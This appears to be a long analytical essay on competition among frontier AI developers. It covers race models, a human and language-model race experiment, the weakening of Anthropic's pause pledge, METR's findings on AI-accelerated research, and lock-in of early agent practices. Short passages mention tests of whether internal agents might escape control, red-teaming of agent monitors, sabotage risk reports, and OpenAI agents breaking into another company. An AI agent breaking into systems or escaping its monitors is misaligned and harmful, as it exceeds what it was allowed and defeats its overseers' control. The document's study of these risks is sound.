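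*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models military races between states and also finds effects in both directions. States that learn they are far apart in the race compete less, while those that learn they are close have more reason to take risks.

Frontier developers release models several times a year and watch each other's releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting than to a single choice. The Armstrong result becomes more relevant near the end of a race, when a developer may think that one final effort will decide the outcome. An evaluator's report might well contain both the information that a rival is keeping to a shared pace and the information that it is one step from AGI. The first should help throughout the race, but the second could do harm if there is no agreement to fall back on.

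### When careful conduct spreads

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model calculate far ahead. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less of its players, who try a strategy, compare results and tend to copy whoever is doing better. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses it to study which strategies would spread among AI developers.

In the model, developers can always follow safety procedures, never follow them, or start by following them and then copy the rival's last move. Safe work costs money and is slower. Unsafe developers move s times as fast but, with probability p, suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers earn a little in each round, and whoever finishes first also wins a large prize.

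Suppose the race is short, so the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Let the prize be 100, and suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5) but run a 60% risk of a setback. Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each. Two unsafe developers expect 20 each, which is worth 30 over the same period because they finish sooner. An unsafe developer racing a safe one expects 60 on the same basis, and the safe one gets nothing. Both developers are better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe, but each does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does.

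In a short race, safe conduct is better for developers as a group once p exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% in this example. It becomes the habit that spreads only once p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. At that point safe conduct earns more on average against a mixture of half safe and half unsafe rivals. The effect of regulation depends on where the risk lies:

- Between 33% and 78%, developers cut corners although they would all gain from being careful, so rules that enforce safety help.
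- Above 78%, the danger to themselves already makes them careful, and rules add little.
- Below 33%, the model counts rules as harmful, because they hold back work whose gains outweigh its risks.

In a long race, regular earnings matter more than the distant prize, and careful conduct spreads more easily. Developers may even be more careful than is good for them as a group. When that happens, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking, for example by monitoring developers less.

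That advice depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. They also test setbacks that hurt the other developers, but these have little effect on the results for short races. A developer who loses everything in either case has the same expected loss from a 30% chance of a failed product as from a 30% chance of a catastrophe. The model therefore can't show that rules would be harmful at any given risk of catastrophe.

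In a short race, adding competitors makes regulation more necessary. With more developers, it is more likely that at least one will cut corners and win, so there are no longer any conditions under which danger alone keeps everyone careful.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, vary which developers compete with each other. The results hardly change when each developer faces the same small number of neighbours, but when a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe conduct becomes much rarer and less regulation is needed. They suggest that regulators could focus on the well-connected minority and let its conduct spread to the others. This seems more useful for the wider AI industry than for frontier developers, who are few and nearly all compete with one another.

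### People and language models in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that turned this kind of race into a two-player game. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 completed the game. Each player ran a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round, then saw what the other had done.

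A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

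Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their points from the game. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) times the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option. In a game of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

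Excluding the first round, people chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time when the risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The 10% group did choose the unsafe option more often, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

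The other player's previous choice mattered more. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, which is the effect in the paper's title, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from an unplanned analysis, and the effect was barely significant in the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant when the researchers left out players' first choices (p = 0.113).

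In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models through the same game, with 60 players' worth of choices from each. Over the first five rounds, unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. For the other five models, the study also gives rates over whole games at each level of risk:

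| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did, and the two GPT models hardly responded at all. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people's play varied far more than any model's.

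These rates are a poor measure of how safety-minded each model is. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22% of the time.

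The human results are better evidence about companies, though still limited. People run companies, and a threat to resume racing relies on the tendency to match a rival's last move. But the players were strangers competing for a few pounds, and they knew the exact risk, which fell only on the winner. The leaders of frontier developers face unknown risks that fall on everyone, and they answer to investors, staff and governments. They can also talk to each other, which the players could not, so the experiment can't show whether two rivals who both wanted to slow down would manage to agree to do so.

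## Has competition weakened or strengthened safety commitments?

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to cut corners after a rival had done so. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a similar response into their safety frameworks, the published policies that list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards each one triggers. Over the same years, developers have begun to disclose far more about the dangers of their models, and competition has contributed to both changes.

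### Safeguards that depend on rivals

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it gave itself permission to respond to a careless rival. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It attached four conditions:

- It must first confirm that the risks really have changed.
- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
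- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet in the cases the clause covers. Suppose a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons. A second such model adds less danger than the first, because anyone who wants that help can already get it, and a third adds less still. Each company could truthfully report a small increase in risk while safeguards weakened across the industry. The last condition limits the damage somewhat, because OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

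Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The obvious worry is that the least careful developer can influence everyone else's standards. Tegmark's institute wants a ban on superintelligence that binds all developers, which would rule out such a clause.

Anthropic adopted a similar clause six months before OpenAI, though nothing shows that OpenAI copied it. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI trace the clause's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed,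 or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government for regulation.

According to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his counterpart at Anthropic both suggested in early 2026 that no single AI company could slow development without help from regulators. That fits Hassabis's conditional support for a pause.

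### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first RSP, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. A later version called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such language. Williams and Freund compare the two:

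| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable | No pledge to pause |
| Effect of rivals | Anthropic starts with strong safeguards and may weaken them if rivals don't match them | Anthropic starts with weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead |
| Protecting models from theft by states | A requirement at a later safety level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
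| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, with a case that risks are acceptable due at the lower one | One threshold, close to the old higher one, with a "strong argument" about safety recommended to the industry |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In the April update, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Every company is free to pause, so this clarification restored none of the old pledge.

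In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had moved slowly and had come to favour competitiveness over safety. In addition, no company could implement some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

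Anthropic also argues in the policy that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund add a less familiar reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to find that it hadn't. There is some evidence that this incentive mattered. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two thresholds for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy abolished that threshold. Anthropic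 still published the report it had promised on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Critics differ over how much the pledge was worth. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the escape clause meant it never strictly had to. They still think the pledge did some good, because releasing a dangerous model in breach of it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and a pause would have been a credible warning. A report that admits unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also fear companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

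In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it for doing so openly. He considered breaking a promise officially better than breaking it silently, and much better than changing the policy just before a release.

Anthropic has changed its rules at awkward moments before. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished some tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, poor-quality work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, it widened the range of insiders whose thefts its security did not have to prevent. Anthropic did not blame competition for either change, and part of the February rewrite should not be blamed on competition either. Without rivals, poor tests would still have made the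 thresholds ambiguous, but it is hard to see why Anthropic would have dropped its pledge to pause.

### More disclosure in place of the pledge

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports explain how dangerous its models are, what protects against the danger and why the company decided to proceed. They can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, which matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has seen it.

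Anthropic sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The new policy requires outside review only in some circumstances, but Anthropic has also arranged reviews voluntarily, and they have found real faults. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the first report's claims about AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, as it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not consider that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

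The August report disclosed an embarrassing problem with one of the commitments that Anthropic had kept. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. Someone who read only the policy would not have known about the gap. The best tests of whether models could do AI research had also saturated, meaning that models now scored too well for the results to be very informative.

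### Twice as fast

The possibility METR raised in its first review soon became the main issue. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's researchers examined internal data on released and unreleased Claude models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They did not test the unreleased models themselves. METR takes donations but no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

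Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how uncertain that figure is. The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the score rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's researchers would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

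METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to help from AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

Individual work had sped up much more than the models had. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In an informal October poll, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave the poll little weight, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why a large gap is plausible. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes like this:

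1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. (If they used to supply 60% of the progress, for example, they would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast.) Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, then labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, which is 4 to 9 times.
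3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the necessary speed-up may be around 10 times.

Cotra stresses that the last figure is very uncertain. Reassuringly, the argument also implies that even a tenfold gain in researchers' speed would only double the pace of progress, because experiments still take compute.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's case. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the RSP, admitted that this made the work harder to check. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redactions resulted directly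 from competition, though publishing the details might well have sped up the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed.

### A threshold met on paper

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It applies when the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress at the old rate within one year, and AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup.

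Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet" a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was a speed-up factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but Brinsa reports that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

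METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader of the public report would have concluded that the models clearly hadn't crossed the threshold, when it was a close call.

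Anthropic changed its position in successive versions of its S-1, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares them:

- 26 October: Anthropic warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened.
- 2 November: It adds that this has happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
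- 10 November: It states that it has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

METR published its two reports on 5 November, between the second and third versions. Anthropic did not say whether the reports had influenced the decision. It based its wording on expectations, and did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much faster they would make its research. Acting on a forecast is sensible when the data lag behind events, but outsiders have little information for judging this one.

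Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. It plans to keep records of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular checks on whether its models behave as intended, and better testing of its safeguards. These measures may make fast progress less dangerous, but they don't limit its speed. The policy recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

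The threshold that Anthropic met in November resembles the higher of the two in its old policy. Under that policy, the company would already have had to make a public case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The clause about rivals might have exempted it, but it would have had to argue publicly that a rival was about to pass the same threshold with weaker protection. Version 3.0 doesn't impose these requirements.

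Anthropic's commercial plans make a voluntary slowdown even less likely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI build its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. It also interprets the prospectus as ruling out Anthropic pacing its development unilaterally, apart from letting in embedded evaluators.

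### The case for a race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that competition can also raise standards, partly through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail". Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public judge the whole industry.

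This is a plausible account of how a company can influence others without any agreement, since skilled researchers are scarce and losing them hurts a company. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, which makes the claim hard to check, and he has an interest in believing it.

Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he believes that its record justifies the strategy.

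A strategy of leading by example limits how far a safety measure can set Anthropic back. Anthropic can adopt measures that let it stay in front while it waits for others to follow, but a measure that loses it the lead also weakens the influence that was supposed to spread the measure. The argument for dropping the pledge to pause was much the same. A company that reasons this way may never find a good time to slow down alone, even if it is sincere about safety.

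Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over what he saw as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic to build systems that people may be unable to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post quoted by Axios. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. If researchers leave a company because it moves too fast, its rivals can also learn that restraint attracts staff, provided there is a more restrained company for the researchers to join.

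### What rivals copied

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for Amodei's view. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Some companies also added filters meant to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now legally require large developers to have frameworks, so they no longer depend on companies copying each other. OpenAI now publishes a separate governance framework to show how it complies.

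System cards, the reports on testing and safety that developers publish with a new model, also spread, but Anthropic did not start the practice. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, six months before the first RSP. This is evidence that good habits can spread between rivals without a safety-minded company leading the race.

Outside testing has spread to several of the largest developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside these companies might escape control, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's website also lists Amazon as a past partner in such pilots, but not xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have let METR attack the systems they use to monitor their own agents. The companies still choose how much to show, and some prefer to keep that choice. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New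 York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits.

Other practices had spread less widely. In March 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with its models. The pledge to pause has fared worst, since it did not last even at Anthropic.

The safety practices that spread among developers took money and staff time but did little to slow development. Anthropic said it had been able to introduce its ASL-3 safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy puts a race to the top in writing by promising to match any rival's more effective safeguards, as long as Anthropic can do so at a comparable cost. As in Gan's model, this kind of safety work doesn't slow the race.

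### Claude Mythos and the cost of restraint

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos from general release is the best-known case of a developer giving up sales for safety. In early tests, the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in some of the world's most important software. A general release would have given criminals the same ability to find flaws, so Anthropic restricted access. Its rivals might have taken the sales it gave up, and it has not said how much those sales were worth.

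Some critics saw the decision to hold back Mythos as marketing, because it let Anthropic advertise a powerful product while taking credit for its restraint. 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes both this view and that of supporters who think the company's warnings are sincere. Both could be right. The same report put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, with $50 billion expected by the end of June. A company growing this fast can delay a product more easily than one struggling to keep up, so Mythos is a mild test of what Anthropic would do under pressure.

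Anthropic held back its most famous model because of the danger of cyberattacks, for which its RSP had no threshold. Version 3.0 of the RSP, published six weeks before the decision, had removed references to cyber operations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that the August report still left cyberattacks out of its main threats. The decision is somewhat reassuring to people who think character and judgement matter more than written rules, but less so to those who want to know in advance what the company will do next time.

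By November 2026, Anthropic had released a later model in the same line, Claude Mythos 5.2. The restriction also hadn't stopped Anthropic from using the original Mythos. In an internal survey reported by 龙, employees estimated that they got about four times as much done with Mythos as they would have without any AI tools. OpenAI came closer to slowing development when it paused parts of its work on frontier models in the summer, but it did so only after its agents had broken into another company.

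## How does an early deployment become a precedent?

Safety frameworks began as one company's voluntary policy and became a legal duty in California on 1 January 2026, a little over two years later. Jack Clark had hoped that norms for AI would turn into law in this way. Companies' first habits in deploying AI agents could spread similarly, including habits that nobody would defend.

Economists call the general pattern path dependence, which means that earlier choices limit what people can sensibly choose now. Lock-in is a state in which an early choice persists because switching has become costly, even if a better choice exists. A first practice can become the rule by at least five routes:

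- Increasing returns: a practice becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so newcomers adopt it too.
- Habits and defaults: users keep the settings they started with and arrange their work around them.
- Protocols: programmers build on a technical standard, and changing it would break what they have built.
- Custom in court: judges who must decide whether a company was careless look at what other companies do.
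- Regulation: legislators write existing practice into law, partly because they know that companies can follow it.

### How chance can decide

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody minds which side of the road to use. At first, drivers use both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers adopt it too. An observer who knew the drivers' preferences could not have predicted which side would win, and the winning side need not be the better one.

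In Arthur's model, two technologies compete and adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Each adoption makes that technology more valuable to later adopters. Each newcomer picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose AI agents can either ask before each purchase or buy first and report afterwards, and the two practices are equally good overall. Half of the companies that deploy agents value asking at 10 points and reporting at 7.5, and the other half value them the other way round. A practice gains 1 point for each company that has already adopted it, because users know it and other software supports it.

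While neither practice leads by more than 2 adopters, every company picks the one it prefers. If reporting gets 3 ahead, even a company that prefers asking will choose reporting, which is now worth 10.5 points to it (7.5 + 3), against 10 for asking. Every later company then chooses reporting too, so reporting's lead keeps growing.

Until one practice is 3 ahead, each company is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. The chance that asking wins is the number of steps from the current position to the point where reporting would win, divided by the 6 steps between the two winning points. At the start that is 3/6, or 50%. It rises to 4/6, or 67%, if the first company prefers asking, and to 5/6, or 83%, if the second does too. On average, one practice gets 3 ahead after nine companies have chosen, and all later companies follow it.

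The subsidy needed to reverse the result soon grows large. Once reporting leads by 3 adopters, a subsidy of just over half a point would keep the next company that prefers asking from choosing reporting. Twenty adopters later, the subsidy would have to exceed 20.5 points. Arthur therefore warns that small taxes and subsidies can't undo lock-in.

All this depends on the gains from adoption continuing to rise. If popularity makes a technology less attractive, for instance by raising the price of its parts, the two technologies share the market. They can also share it if those gains level off. That could easily happen with purchases by agents, since users may find either practice easy enough once they have seen it a few times.

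Arthur thinks the most common case in practice involves less luck. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. This case is more worrying for AI agents. Light supervision may be sensible for an agent that makes small mistakes on small tasks, but people may keep it for later agents that can do much more damage.

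### Habits, agents and protocols

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies Arthur's idea to people who hand work to AI. They can save time by accepting the output by default and checking it only when errors become obvious. Once most people do this, careful users fall behind and feel pressure to do the same. Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in" and models it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone checked.

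Hila also changes Arthur's formula so that, beyond some level of adoption, the quality of the work falls because errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them. But the advantage of working the way others do keeps growing, so a habit can remain each person's best choice even as it gets worse.

The paper is theoretical and contains no data. It allows that lock-in may collapse as undetected errors pile up, that a stubborn minority may keep checking, or that employers may impose rules. Its main contribution is a reason why careful individuals might not be enough to preserve a careful habit.

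Agents may also pass practices to each other. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), if government departments use connected agents, one office's way of scoring citizens could spread to the others and become the norm. The agents would then filter out evidence against it, and apparent agreement between departments might be one early mistake repeated many times. This too is an argument, not an experimental result.

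How hard it is to correct such a norm depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can change them all. Companies that share a platform have to agree on changes. On the open internet, no central authority can order a change.

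The internet's early protocols are the usual example of a design that outlived the conditions it suited. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that they served a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988, the Morris worm, a program written by a student, spread to between 5% and 10% of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses it exposed were still there after the network moved into commercial use, and by then many organisations depended on the design.

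Dependence on existing standards also makes new ones hard to start. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a label that agents would show to the websites they visit. According to the paper, the label would identify only some agents if only some companies used it. A website couldn't assume that an unlabelled visitor was human until nearly every agent carried a label. Early labels would therefore bring little benefit, and companies may keep deploying agents without them.

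### What courts and legislators do with custom

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed the forecasts. The master of another tow acted on a forecast and took shelter in time, and three more tows followed.

At the time, only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner could say it had followed common practice. In *The T. J. Hooper*, a US federal appeals court ruling, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts "must in the end say what is required" (main passage reprinted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a teaching sheet for economics students).

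This was easier than it sounds because a good radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and there was no settled custom to overrule, since some tugs had radios and others didn't. Later courts have not always read the case broadly. According to vLex's entry on the 1932 case, a federal court in Ohio cited it in 1972 for the view that judges override an industry's custom only when later technology shows the custom to be negligent.

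Custom is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of what care the law requires. This gives a careful AI developer some influence over the others. If it adopts a cheap safeguard that works, its rivals will find it harder to tell a court that nobody could have expected them to do the same. This version of Amodei's race to the top doesn't rely on rivals' goodwill, but it works only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

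Legislators tend to defer more to established practice. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, saying it "would formalize practices" that many of those developers already followed. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic argued that it would stop companies from quietly dropping these practices as competition intensified.

That was partly right. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Less than two months after the law took effect, the company removed its pledge to pause from the voluntary policy. The law preserved the practice of publishing a framework but did not stop Anthropic from dropping its most demanding promise. Legislation that copies existing practice is likely to work this way, because it requires what most companies already do.

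### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early to prevent lock-in is hard, even if preventing it is easier than undoing it. David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, explained why in 1980, in an argument that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, people can still control a technology but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow".

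According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, one reason for the second half of the dilemma is that groups with an interest in keeping the technology grow up around it. The example of agents' purchases shows both halves. The right subsidy costs half a point at the start and more than 20 points later, but at the start nobody knows which practice will need it.

Bommasani and colleagues call the early internet a "missed opportunity" and conclude that governments should assess risks and build in safety while designs are still flexible. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) rejects this as bad history. It points out that in 1975 neither the Internet Protocol nor personal computers existed, and the researchers never intended to build a global public network. It argues that regulators would have guessed wrong about most of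 the problems. It also cites OSI, an official, government-backed set of networking standards that lost to the internet's working software.

The criticism of the history is fair, because the final version of the California report still says that researchers had identified the weaknesses behind the Morris worm "decades earlier", although the network's protocols did not exist two decades earlier. But the review accepts that foresight is possible three or four years ahead. That would have been little use to someone in 1975 trying to secure the internet of 2005, but it is a long time in AI, where models could barely use tools in 2023 and their successors broke into other companies in 2026.

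Collingridge's suggestions, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping several options open, making decisions easy to correct and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure, and he did not think better prediction was the answer. For agents, his advice would mean focusing less on finding the right rule now and more on making sure people can still change it in three years, for example by putting a review date in the law.

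### Do inferior standards really lock in?

In *Path Dependence*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), the best-known sceptics, separate three claims that people often confuse. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may persist and look regrettable later, although nobody could have known better at the time. Or it may persist although a better alternative is known and worth the cost of switching. Only the last is a failure that policy could fix, and they find no convincing case of it in private markets.

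Their theoretical objection starts from an example in Arthur's later article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). These are some of the payoffs to a new adopter:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

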